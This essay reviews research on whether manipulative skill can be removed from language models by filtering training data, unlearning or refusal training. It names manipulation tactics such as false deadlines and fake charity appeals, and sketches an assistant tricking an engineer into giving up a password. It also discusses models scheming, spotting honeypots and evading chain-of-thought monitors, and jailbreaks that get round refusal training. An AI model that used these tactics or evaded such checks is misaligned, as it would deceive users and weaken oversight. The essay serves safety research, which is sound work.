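# Can Manipulation and Persuasion Be Removed from Language Models as Knowledge?

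## What manipulation, knowledge and removal mean

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting the next word across a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing. A developer who does not want a model to help anyone grow a pathogen can search that collection for laboratory protocols and remove them before training. Developers also worry about models that talk people into things, such as sending money to a fraudster or giving up a password. What would a developer remove to make a model unable to manipulate?

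The most obvious examples of text that could teach a model to manipulate people are fraud scripts, propaganda manuals and seduction guides. But *Othello* could too, since it shows in detail how Iago deceives Othello, and so could advertising copy, sermons, and advice columns in which readers describe manipulative relatives. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) point out that the training text contains both instruction in persuasion techniques and a great deal of language written to persuade. A filter could plausibly find the instruction, but the persuasive language is scattered through much of what people write to each other.

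Part of a model's skill at manipulation may depend on particular material that a developer can remove. Alternatively, manipulation may be ordinary language and psychology used for bad ends, in which case no important part of the skill depends on such material. Or perhaps the developer should leave the ability alone and change the model's tendency to use it. Experiments can help decide between these possibilities, but only once we have defined manipulation, knowledge and removal.

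### Persuasion and its relatives

Persuasion is an intentional effort to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. Jones and Bergen treat it as one type of influence, which also includes coercion, and add that the target can in principle resist persuasion. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence that the other person can inspect. On their account, manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Deception is manipulation through false beliefs.

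Writers differ over whether persuasion includes manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, while granting that people often confuse the two. Jones and Bergen prefer a wide sense that includes both, because an experimenter who tells a person or a model to change someone's mind will probably get a mixture of honest and dishonest tactics, and there may be no clear line between them. For example, a speaker who tells only the truth, but only the part that favours his side, is hard to classify.

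Propaganda, social engineering and influence operations are activities, and each involves more than manipulation. Propaganda is material that a government, party or movement spreads to win over a mass audience, usually by telling one side of the story. A recruitment poster, for example, is propaganda even though it hides nothing. Social engineering, a term from the security trade, means deceiving a person into giving access, money or information, as when a caller poses as the IT department and asks for a password. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert, campaign to shift the opinions or behaviour of a population. It may hide only who is speaking, as when an invented local newspaper prints true stories. It also needs accounts, money, a schedule and a way to get past platforms' moderators. Much of what its organisers know therefore has little to do with influencing people's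 minds, and looks more like the ordinary information that a filter can find.

### What marks manipulation off

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with an example in which Irving has tried, without success, to give Tonya reasons to do one thing rather than another. The entry lists ten tactics he might try next, including charming her, exaggerating the advantages of his option, making her feel guilty, nagging her, threatening to sulk, and making her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. These tactics can be described without saying what Irving wants. He might want to borrow a car, or to keep Tonya from going back to an abusive partner.

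Philosophers have tried to find out what such tactics have in common. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that the target could not easily become aware of. This fits gaslighting and many framing tricks but not nagging, which is hard to miss. Others treat manipulation as trickery, an attempt to give someone a false belief, a misplaced fear or undeserved guilt, with Iago as their model case. This account also leaves out nagging, along with plain peer pressure. Defining manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion covers both but leaves out pure misdirection. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined it as either deceiving people or playing on their weaknesses, which covers more cases but does not explain why one word should apply to both. Felicia Ackerman and, more recently, Shlomo Cohen have concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient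 conditions exists. Cohen holds that clear manipulation shades into clear non-manipulation with no boundary between them.

The speaker's state of mind matters too. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. For Michael Klenk, it is enough that the manipulator doesn't care whether his method shows the other person any real reasons. On either view, the same words can be manipulation from one speaker and honest advice from another. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Both statements are true, and some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first. Philosophers still disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this effect is manipulating the patient. Their disagreement is about the psychological mechanism and the motive, not the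 medical content of the sentence.

A workable definition of manipulation is influence that covertly exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by deception or pressure. The definition fits nagging poorly, because nagging is open pressure, but it covers the cases that worry developers most.

The disagreement makes removal harder, because someone has to decide which text counts as manipulation. Two biologists will mostly agree that a document deals with pathogens, because they can judge by its subject matter. Subject matter identifies manipulation only in special cases, such as a fraud script or a handbook for interrogators. Otherwise, the label depends on how the influence works and the motive behind it, which the text may not show. Emotional language is also a poor guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives graphic warnings about smoking as an example of an appeal that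 does not work through reasons alone but is not obviously manipulative.

Motive raises a further difficulty when the speaker is a program, because researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. Jones and Bergen leave that dispute open and look at how the behaviour arises. A model may produce persuasive or deceptive text because its training data contained examples, because developers later rewarded it for such text, or because the prompt asked for it. Jones and Bergen reserve "strategic deception" for a system that can produce true statements but deceives selectively when rewards or instructions favour it. An experimenter can test for that without deciding whether the model means anything by its output. The three origins also matter for removal, since leaving documents out of the training data directly affects only the first.

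### Facts, skills and willingness

In the 1980s Soviet intelligence spread the story that the United States had created the AIDS virus. A model can store facts about this campaign, such as who ran it and where the story first appeared. Fitting an argument to a particular listener is a skill. It involves, for example, noticing that a man distrusts doctors but trusts his brother, and choosing what to tell him accordingly. The skill draws on theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends. Willingness is whether the model tries to manipulate when someone asks it to, or when doing so would serve some other task. Researchers measure ability and willingness separately because a model may have the facts and the skill but still decline, or may comply and write something that convinces nobody.

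Knowledge of a subject can also help a model persuade. Few people understand how the greenhouse effect works, and Jones and Bergen suggest that a model could shift attitudes to climate change simply by clearing up misunderstandings. They also cite work by Costello and colleagues, who found that models could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories and attributed this partly to the models' familiarity with obscure versions of those theories. People use language models in large part for this kind of knowledge, so a developer might be willing to remove the details of an old disinformation campaign but probably wouldn't remove climate science.

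Philosophers have long debated how skills differ from knowledge of facts. Gilbert Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) that knowing how to do something cannot be defined as knowing that certain things are true. He imagines a chess player who memorizes every rule and tactical maxim a stronger opponent can give him but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim the position calls for. Another maxim about when to apply the others would not help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle also gives persuading juries as an example of knowing how. The best-known reply, Stanley and Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001), argues that knowing how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On this view, someone who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that they could swim that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge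 How* gives the standard objection: a beginner learns this fact when an instructor points at a swimmer, but still does not know how to swim. Defenders of the view, called intellectualists, often answer that the swimmer must grasp the fact in a practical way, but critics find this answer obscure or circular. Stanley's *Know How* (2011) argues that the puzzle comes from wrongly picturing facts as things people only contemplate, when knowledge of a fact can be directly involved in action.

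This dispute matters less for removal than one might expect. Both sides can accept that the chess player's recitation falls short of skill, so both can accept that a model might hold every sentence of a manipulation manual and still manipulate badly. Ryle also argues that people can have a skill before anyone states its rules, which matters more here. People argued well before Aristotle wrote down any rules of inference, and logicians drew the rules from that practice. If persuasion is similar, a developer could remove every manual and leave the skill intact. But Ryle was writing about people, who learn from practice in the world as well as from reading. A language model gets both maxims and examples from text during its initial training, so it is an open question whether its facts and skills can be separated in the same way.

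There is a little direct evidence that a language model's ability to describe a strategy can differ from its ability to carry one out. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) gave two small OpenAI models tasks about spatial competition, the branch of economics that deals with where rival sellers locate. On one group of tasks, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy between 18.5% and 33.3% of the time, depending on the set-up, but carried one out 0% of the time in four of the five set-ups and 3.7% in the fifth. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one set-up it described and executed correct strategies equally often, at 25.9%. So small models can describe correct strategies more often than they carry them out, at least on an economics exercise. A developer who hopes to delete a skill by deleting facts needs to know whether a model can also perform well without access to the maxims, and these results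 leave that open.

*Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (2024) compared factual and procedural knowledge by giving models one or both along with each question. It tested 32 openly available models on 13 datasets of mathematics, commonsense and reasoning questions. Factual knowledge helped more in most tasks. Test questions may favour facts more than a conversation with a frightened pensioner does, so the result is only weak evidence about manipulation.

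### Filtering, unlearning and refusal training

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in the text collection. In post-training, developers train it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests.

Data filtering happens before pre-training. The developer describes the unwanted material with a list of terms or with examples, and often trains a smaller program, called a classifier, to score how closely each document resembles it. The developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold and trains the model on the rest, so nothing needs to be erased afterwards. However, the developer has to choose what to remove before paying for the training run. Any threshold will also be either strict enough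 to remove some harmless text, such as a bank's warnings about fraud, or loose enough to let some fraud scripts through. Filters of this kind keep or remove whole documents, so they can remove a manual on emotional blackmail, but can only remove the emotional blackmail in a family novel by removing the entire novel.

Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the material. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe the aim as a system that no longer retains or exhibits the knowledge or behaviour in a chosen body of text, while its performance on unrelated tasks stays the same. The most intuitive method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards. Let *L* stand for the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly, and θ for the parameters. Training repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss,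 and gradient ascent takes a step that raises it on the unwanted text:

- ordinary training: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)
- gradient ascent on the unwanted text: θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the size of the step. The same parameters serve many purposes, so the backward steps can damage other abilities. To protect those abilities, developers often mix in ordinary training on text that exercises them. Other methods search for the parameters that encode the unwanted knowledge and edit or delete them.

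Refusal training is part of post-training. The developer collects requests that the model should turn down, pairs them with refusals, and trains the model to refuse. This changes how the model responds to a request, but the knowledge behind the answer can stay in place, and a user who finds a wording that gets around the training, a "jailbreak", may still get the answer. Manipulation is harder to cover with refusal training because a harmful request can look the same as a harmless one. A request for the synthesis of a nerve agent is easy to recognize as dangerous, but a grandson and a thief could both request the same warm letter asking a grandmother for a loan.

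Barez and colleagues think unlearning is most promising for privacy, where the developer wants to remove specific, identifiable records, and they doubt that it can control broad capabilities. For example, a model that has lost one chemical synthesis route may rebuild the capability by combining harmless knowledge it kept. They also argue that removing specific knowledge cannot reliably change a model's values, because values emerge from everything else the model has learned. A named campaign's internal documents seem somewhat like the privacy case, while the skill of reading a listener seems much closer to a broad capability, although their argument rests mainly on examples from chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

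### Forget sets, retain sets and the meaning of "removed"

To make a model unlearn something, a developer needs two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains material on which the model must not get worse. Suppose the target is a phone scam in which the caller pretends to be a grandchild in jail who needs bail money immediately. The forget set might contain 500 call scripts from scammers, with their notes on what to say when the victim hesitates. The retain set would contain police advice about the same scam, charity appeals, training material for crisis lines, and ordinary conversations between grandchildren and grandparents.

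The developer then checks that the model writes call scripts no better than one that had never seen the 500, and that it still explains as well as before how a pensioner can recognise the fraud. These requirements conflict because good police advice explains that the caller will claim to be in jail and will beg the victim to tell nobody, which is most of the script. Virology has similar overlaps, but a step-by-step protocol contains details that a general textbook can leave out, and it is harder to name the detail that separates a fraudulent plea from a sincere one. Recombination is again a problem, because a model that knows how grandchildren talk, that fear makes people hurry and that bail is payable in cash has most of the parts it needs to write a new script.

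Failing to produce the script is weak evidence that the model has lost it, because the model may have learned only to avoid the topic. In that case the material should be called "suppressed", and "removed" only if it does not return when someone retrains the model on related material. In a relearning test, the developer retrains the model on 250 of the 500 scripts and asks about the other 250. If details found only in the second half come back, such as the name of an invented law firm or the courier's cover story, the model must have retained them, because they were not in the scripts used for retraining. Barez and colleagues list resistance to relearning as a property that evaluations should check, and they cite several studies in which a few examples were enough to bring unlearned knowledge back.

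In practice, the strict standard matters more when users can retrain the model. If a company keeps the parameters on its own servers and offers no retraining service, suppression may be enough protection against many users. But anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it to restore the suppressed knowledge.

The test is harder to interpret for skills. Knowing the name of one invented law firm does not help a model guess another, but practice on 250 scripts of fraudulent calls will make almost any model better at the next one. If the ability comes back after retraining, the model may have kept it all along or just learned it. To tell which, an experimenter has to retrain both the unlearned model and a second model that had never seen any of the scripts, using the same 250 for each. If the unlearned model improves faster, some of the skill had survived.

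## The view that part of manipulative skill is removable knowledge

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Fabien Roger, who works on AI safety, argues most directly for removing persuasion from a language model as knowledge. He wants developers to remove dangerous information from a model's weights (its parameters) instead of training the model not to mention it. His main worry is a model that tries to take control from the people who run it, and he suggests removing what such a model would need to know.

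Roger thinks some of the information on his list would be very hard for a model to rediscover, namely biology, especially virology, and most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory that built it. A model with enough time to think could probably work out the rest: how a misaligned AI might gain power, known types of software vulnerability, known jailbreaks and "known persuasion strategies". Roger makes an exception for models used to defend against these things. A developer with a good removal method could train one model and then produce versions with different knowledge, such as one that includes persuasion strategies for researchers who study defences against persuasion, and one without them for office work.

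Roger does not say which strategies he means. They would presumably include asking for a small favour before a large one, and inventing a deadline so that the other person has no time to check. Salespeople, psychologists and fraud investigators have named and described many such tactics, so a filter would have at least some text to find.

### Skills that depend on information

A sceptic will reply that persuading someone is a skill, and that a developer cannot delete a skill in the way one might delete a date. Roger answers this in a side note, with programming as his example. His argument has four steps:

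1. A model needs certain information to exercise a skill. To write in the programming language Python it has to know Python's syntax, and to write a recursive function (one that calls itself) it has to know certain patterns.
2. Current models cannot work this information out from scratch when they need it, especially without space to write down intermediate steps.
3. A developer can make a model unlearn this information just as it might unlearn something that is more obviously a fact.
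4. A developer can therefore take away most skills by removing the information behind them.

Roger doesn't explicitly apply the argument to persuasion, but it is easy to do so. Suppose a fraudster wants a model to write to people in the name of the tax office. The model needs to have learned what letters from the tax office look like, which debts the office pursues, and that a threat of arrest by five o'clock will stop many people from ringing back to check. Without this information, a model could still write fluent and polite English, but it would have little basis for choosing what to write.

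This argument is compatible with Ryle's example of the chess player, which shows only that memorizing maxims is not enough for skill. Roger needs only the weaker claim that some information is necessary. A player who has never learned how the knight moves will lose, however good his judgement is. Roger also uses "information" broadly, so the patterns behind recursive functions include whatever a model has picked up from reading thousands of programs, even if no textbook states it. This broad meaning makes the first step of his argument more plausible but the third step harder, because a developer has to remove what the model learned from examples as well as from manuals.

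A commenter on Roger's post questioned the third step for a different reason. Research on the inner workings of models suggests that they use different circuits for memorized facts and skills, so the two might respond differently to unlearning. The commenter thought this could even make skills easier to remove. Researchers have located and edited the circuit behind a skill in a few cases, but they have not managed to interpret the circuits that hold large collections of unrelated facts.

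Roger's case is about what good removal would achieve, since the methods he and Aghyad Deeb tested mostly hid facts without removing them. He has hopes for data filtering and for a future technique that reverses memorization. He also suggests teaching the model false facts that it cannot distinguish from true ones. A model would struggle to hack its way out of a data centre if 90% of the vulnerabilities it had learned were fake, because trying a fake one would probably get it caught. False persuasion strategies would probably protect people less well, because a salesman whose pitch fails can usually try another, and a model could check a strategy against everything else it has read about people. The simplest version of teaching false facts failed in Roger and Deeb's tests, and Roger grants that false facts could also mislead honest users.

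### What removal would not prevent

Roger names two abilities that he thinks developers cannot reasonably remove. One is applying allowed knowledge to disallowed uses. If a developer wants a model to help students with cybersecurity exercises but not criminals with cyberattacks, removing information won't help, because both need the same information. He adds that probably nothing can help, since it is very hard to know whether a user's intentions are legitimate. When a commenter objected that this was a problem of checking identities, Roger replied that a company can almost never tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker, and that insiders can misuse a model too.

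This limit matters more for persuasion than for most subjects. A health service that wants smokers to quit needs to know how to hold a reluctant reader's attention, make a distant risk feel real and get someone to commit to a date. Someone running a fraudulent investment scheme needs the same knowledge. A developer who wants a model to help with health campaigns has to leave that knowledge in, so Roger's proposal could apply only to strategies with few honest uses.

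The other ability is to rediscover the removed information or relearn it from the prompt. A fraudster could paste ten pages of sales tactics into the conversation and ask the model to follow them. Roger accepts that removal cannot stop this and that developers would need other safeguards, such as monitoring. He also expects the problem to grow as models become more capable. He thinks removal could help during a period when models are already dangerous and useful but still depend on what they have memorized, though it would not reduce the risk from a radically superintelligent system.

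### Making the model work it out in writing

Roger thinks a model could rediscover persuasion strategies, but he still wants to remove them because the model would probably have to write down its reasoning to reinvent them, and a person or another program could read it. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but a model that has memorized a tactic can use it without working it out there first.

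A company's AI assistant might try to get an administrator's password that it isn't supposed to have. If it has learned the standard tricks, it can immediately tell a junior engineer that an audit begins in twenty minutes and his manager is unreachable. If it hasn't, it may first have to work out in writing who has the password, what would worry him and how to keep him from asking a colleague. A monitor that reads this reasoning can block the message before the engineer sees it.

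The argument depends on somebody reading the chain of thought, and Roger says that removing persuasion strategies helps if developers do at least basic monitoring. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer has no reason to do that monitoring. Removing the strategies would make his model use some extra computing time and perhaps lower the quality of its output, which is a much smaller benefit than the one Roger describes.

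Persuasion may also be harder for a monitor to recognize than hacking. A model that is planning to break into a server will mention servers and passwords, but if a model notes that an engineer is anxious about an audit and would prefer a short message, it might be planning a trick or just being considerate. Some tactics, such as flattery, may also be so simple that a model can reinvent them without writing anything down. Roger's argument is strongest for schemes with several stages, in which the model has to decide whom to approach, in what order and with what story.

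### Systems that know little about people

Five years before Roger's post, *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) suggested a more radical approach, building advanced AI that has little knowledge of people in the first place. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, wrote it with Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They use "human models" to mean what a system learns about human preferences, thinking or behaviour, and argue that such models make the system harder to check and more dangerous when something goes wrong.

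Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The developers first test it on invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs supported by arguments and figures. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about what people find convincing, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it has learned what people approve of, it may produce a design that only looks good, since that can be easier than producing one that works. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, so that her mark increasingly reflects skill at passing exams rather than knowledge of the subject. Similarly, if an AI models its judges, their approval is weaker evidence that its design is good.

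Their other main concern is bugs, because developers may design a safe system and still make a mistake when they build it. A faulty system with a good psychological model of its overseers could infer what they will overlook and how they will respond to its behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error in a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them. They add that detailed simulations of people might be able to suffer, and that a system that predicts people may develop parts with goals of their own, although they think this is only slightly more likely than in other systems.

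Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that building systems without models of people has drawbacks. People direct AI systems to useful work by telling them what people want, so it is unclear how to make good use of a system that has no model of people. Even the transit problem is about a service for human passengers, and Kumar and Garrabrant point out that an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well at many tasks. They do not present their arguments as decisive, and mainly ask for more practical research on an approach they think others have neglected.

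Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, developed the idea into a more definite plan called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model purely on abstract STEM problems and inspect its internal workings to make sure that it was not modelling anything else. Hubinger expected that a model without complex models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people. It might still be extremely valuable, since it could work on problems such as protein folding and help cure major diseases.

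Hubinger saw STEM AI's narrowness as one of its biggest weaknesses. Its safety comes from its ignorance of people, so nobody could use it to study how to make other AI systems respect human wishes. He also worried that its inventions might make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. The restriction might also fail, because a system that reasons only about science could still create another system that reasons about other things.

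Critics can also object that a system that knows little about people is harder to supervise. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that most leading proposals for supervising advanced AI have human modelling built in. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and each has an incentive to learn what convinces the judge. Human feedback on a system's reasoning also gives the system information about the person providing it. A developer who withholds all such information may reduce the risk of manipulation but increase the risk that the system learns to reason in some other harmful way without anyone noticing.

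Paul Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considered a related use of the idea. A model trained to give answers that people like can do well by answering honestly or by predicting what a human would say. If the developer hides enough about humans, prediction becomes harder and honesty may become the easier option. But Christiano had a strong background concern about "security through obscurity", security engineers' term for protection that works only until someone discovers a secret. The method depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He thought moderate leaks might be fine but said the situation would make him quite uncomfortable. His objection also applies to Roger's persuasion strategies, and Roger largely concedes it by predicting that rediscovery will become more of a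 problem.

These proposals are hard to apply to a language model, which learns by predicting what people wrote and so has to learn a lot about people. Kumar and Garrabrant write that an AI trained in a computer-generated world seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Their proposal is therefore more an alternative to language models than a way to repair them.

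In *Knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers* (2021), Hubinger discussed an experiment on a particular relation, such as a person's place of birth. Erasing the values stored in roughly 5 to 30 neurons made a model lose around 40–60% of its knowledge of that relation. He thought that a much larger version of the technique might eventually repair an existing model by ensuring that it was not modelling humans. But place of birth is a single relation that is easy to specify. To erase a model's understanding of people, someone would have to list everything that understanding consists of, including what embarrasses teenagers and why lonely people answer messages from strangers.

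### Filtering for character and scheming

Researchers have since returned to shaping what language models learn, with narrower targets. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens (words and pieces of words), whereas earlier filters removed whole documents. Such a filter could in principle remove the emotional blackmail from a family novel and leave the rest of the book. Rathi and Radford tested it on medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and it greatly weakened small models' medical ability with little loss in other subjects. They name both disinformation campaigns and biological weapons as things developers do not want models to help with.

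At the end of their paper, Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could also change how a model tends to behave. A developer might filter for "fuzzy" characteristics to shift the model's character, or reduce the number of stories about misaligned AI in case models learn to act like the AI in them. They also propose limiting a model's ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, by removing text about how researchers test and monitor AI systems. This would include text about chain-of-thought monitoring and "honeypots", situations that researchers set up to tempt a model into misbehaving. They hypothesize that their results extend to all these cases, but did not test any of them.

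The suggestion about scheming is the most plausible of these because it concerns facts. A model that has never read about honeypots is less likely to recognize one, and text about them probably uses a fairly distinctive vocabulary. Character is a harder case. Rathi and Radford cite research in which filtering made models less toxic, meaning less abusive, which is some reason to think filters can affect something as vague as character. But they also cite findings that models trained on less toxic text become worse at recognizing toxicity.

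They found no such problem with medicine, where one version of token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. They suggest that the filtered model could distinguish words it had seen in training from words it had not, whereas a model trained with toxic text filtered out will still have seen the same words in harmless contexts. Manipulation seems much closer to toxicity in this respect, because a model will have seen "trust me" and "there isn't much time" in thousands of innocent conversations whatever the filter removes. If the comparison holds, a model trained with manipulative text filtered out might also be worse at warning users that someone is manipulating them.

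Rathi and Radford admit another weakness in their method, which is that their classifier looks for text about the unwanted subject, while they want to remove text that improves the unwanted ability. Some influential text may escape because its connection to the ability is less obvious. The two kinds of text seem to overlap heavily in medicine but may not in manipulation, since *Othello* could teach a model more than an encyclopedia entry on deception. Rathi and Radford also say that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses. For models that a company keeps on its own servers, they suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a full one, much as Roger proposes versions for people who work on defences.

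### What would have to be true

The view holds only if the tactics that matter are concentrated in text that a developer can identify. Python meets this condition quite well. Its code is easy to recognize and sits mostly in program files and tutorials, so a filter could remove nearly all of it without removing any novels. For persuasion, only written instruction meets the condition, because persuasive language itself appears throughout ordinary writing.

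A model can learn a skill from small amounts of scattered text. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase or sentence, and that researchers could still get some basic French out of it. They use this example to argue for filtering tokens, since a token filter can remove the French from an English page. But a sentence of emotional pressure in an ordinary family argument is much harder to spot than French on an English page.

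The view also requires that a model without the tactics could not easily rebuild them. The comparison with Python favors Roger's side here, because Python's syntax is largely a convention and most persuasion tactics are not. General knowledge about computers doesn't reveal that a Python function begins with "def", but a model that knows people check less when they are in a hurry can infer the tactic of setting a false deadline.

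The material that remains may also reveal what was removed. Another commenter on Roger's post suspected that removing everything about Harry Potter from a model would leave a hole of that shape, which a little retraining would quickly fill. Roger replied that if the hole is so easy to fill, a user or a misaligned model might be able to fill it too. Similarly, a developer would want to keep police advice about a scam, but that advice would leave an outline of the missing script.

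Rathi and Radford also suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip past a filter or that it finds with a search tool. They think filtering would still be worthwhile, for much the same reason as Roger. The model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar task, which would give a monitor more evidence. The view can therefore hold even if a model can rebuild a removed ability, as long as rebuilding it is slow and visible. Slow, visible rebuilding is more plausible for a long fraud that depends on how a particular bank verifies its customers than for flattery, which children learn without explicit instruction.

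## The view that manipulation is general competence put to a bad use

A sceptic can grant that a developer could remove some written tactics and still deny that the model would manipulate people any less well. On this view, a good manipulator knows much the same things as a good teacher or negotiator and uses them for something else. The argument runs as follows:

1. Manipulation draws on fluent language, ordinary psychology and inference about the listener, and on little else.
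2. Teaching, therapy, negotiation, fiction and fraud prevention need these same abilities, so a developer has to leave them in.
3. A model that keeps the abilities can recombine them to manipulate people.
4. Therefore no forget set removes manipulation and spares the rest.

The claims about ingredients and recombination are empirical, since experiments on models could refute either. The claim about honest work is partly empirical, but it also depends on what the developer wants the model to do. The words "and on little else" matter because, if manipulation needed an ingredient of its own, a developer could remove that ingredient and leave everything else alone.

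### Two charity appeals

Suppose a children's hospital emails its past donors to ask for money. A fraudster with no connection to the hospital emails the same people.

| Component | Honest appeal | Fraudulent appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid case | A girl who is waiting for a heart operation | A girl the writer has invented |
| Deadline | A donor will match every gift that arrives by Friday | The same offer, but the donor does not exist |
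| Named beneficiary | The hospital, which will receive the money | The same hospital, which will receive nothing |
| Request | £20 | £20 |

Writing either email requires knowing that readers respond more to one sick child than to a count of sick children, that people put off giving unless something hurries them, that they trust a name they recognize, and that they agree easily to a small, definite sum. The two emails could even use the same words, but they differ in whether the girl and the donor exist, where the money goes and what the sender wants. A model given only the sender's request may have no way to find out any of this.

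*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) includes a harmless version of this problem. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the public policy part, participants discussed a policy with the model and could then donate some of a small bonus to a non-profit that shared their final view. The researchers had invented the non-profit, as they explained afterwards, and they barred participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look it up. A filter that reads only the text of an appeal similarly cannot check whether the organisation behind it exists.

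Akbulut and colleagues also list eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, pressure to conform, false promises and false urgency. A promise or a deadline counts only if it is false, so the Friday deadline is a manipulative cue in the fraudster's email but useful information in the hospital's. Appeals to guilt and fear are easier to recognize from the wording, but plenty of honest charities use both.

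Checking whether every statement is true would not separate honest appeals from manipulative ones either, because true statements can mislead when they omit an important fact. A charity could describe a real girl who needs a real operation and leave out that an insurer has already agreed to pay for it.

This comparison supports the sceptic's view of how the fraudster influences the reader, but it covers only the writing. The fraudster also has to collect the money without being traced, which takes knowledge that has few honest uses.

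### Does manipulation need insight into the listener?

Someone writing a manipulative email to thousands of people needs only general knowledge of psychology. Manipulating a person in conversation seems to require more, because the manipulator has to work out what that person knows and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasion in conversation requires this.

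The experiment was a game in which a persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, while the target knows only part and starts out favouring one that the persuader does not want. If the target learns two particular facts, it switches to the persuader's choice, but if it learns all the facts, it switches to the third proposal, which the persuader also dislikes. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others. In one version the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and in the other it has to ask.

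In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, won 65% of games when it could see the target's knowledge and preferences, but only 6% when it had to ask about them. Human persuaders won 22% and 29%, respectively. When they had to ask, the humans asked more questions than o3 and revealed fewer facts, 2.5 per game against 5.3. Moore and colleagues describe o3's disclosures as scattershot.

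The result changed when people played the program's role with assigned preferences. Even when it had to ask about the target's preferences, o3 won 51% of games, against 34% for human persuaders. These figures come from only 43 and 44 games, because the researchers excluded many in which the target had not understood the assigned preferences. The 17-point lead was not statistically significant, but o3's lead was significant when persuaders could see the target's preferences. A third experiment, which measured changes in people's own opinions, found a similar pattern.

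Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their mental states, for example through rhetoric. Human targets may also reveal what they want without being asked. So the claim about ingredients is too strong if it means that manipulation always needs careful inference about the listener. But if there are several ways to persuade someone, the developer's task is harder, because removing one of the abilities involved will leave the others. Newer models may well plan better than o3 did, but they would still have the cruder methods.

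Manipulation may instead depend heavily on a few dirty tricks, which a developer might be able to find and remove. Akbulut and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini that had the same hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told one version to use the manipulative cues. They did not tell the other to use any, and forbade it to deceive people or invent information. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a model.

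On public policy, both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, and the two did not differ significantly. In the finance task, where participants divided money between a safe fund and a risky one, the version with the cues was better at strengthening existing views, but no better at reversing views or getting people to stake their bonus. In the health task, about invented food supplements, the version with the cues reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did.

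The policy result fits the sceptic's view, because the model did as well with one-sided argument as with instructions to use the tricks. The health result fits it less well. The tricks do add something in some settings, so a developer would gain by removing them if that were possible.

### What honest work needs

A maths teacher has to guess which wrong rule a pupil is following. A therapist has to notice what a patient avoids saying, and a negotiator has to work out which concession the other side cares about most. All three need to understand another person and choose their words accordingly, as a fraudster does.

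A novelist writing about a confidence trickster has to invent lies that another character would plausibly believe. Jones and Bergen discuss a proposal by Evans and colleagues to let otherwise truthful models produce such useful falsehoods as long as a caveat comes first, but point out that a malicious user could delete the caveat and publish the rest.

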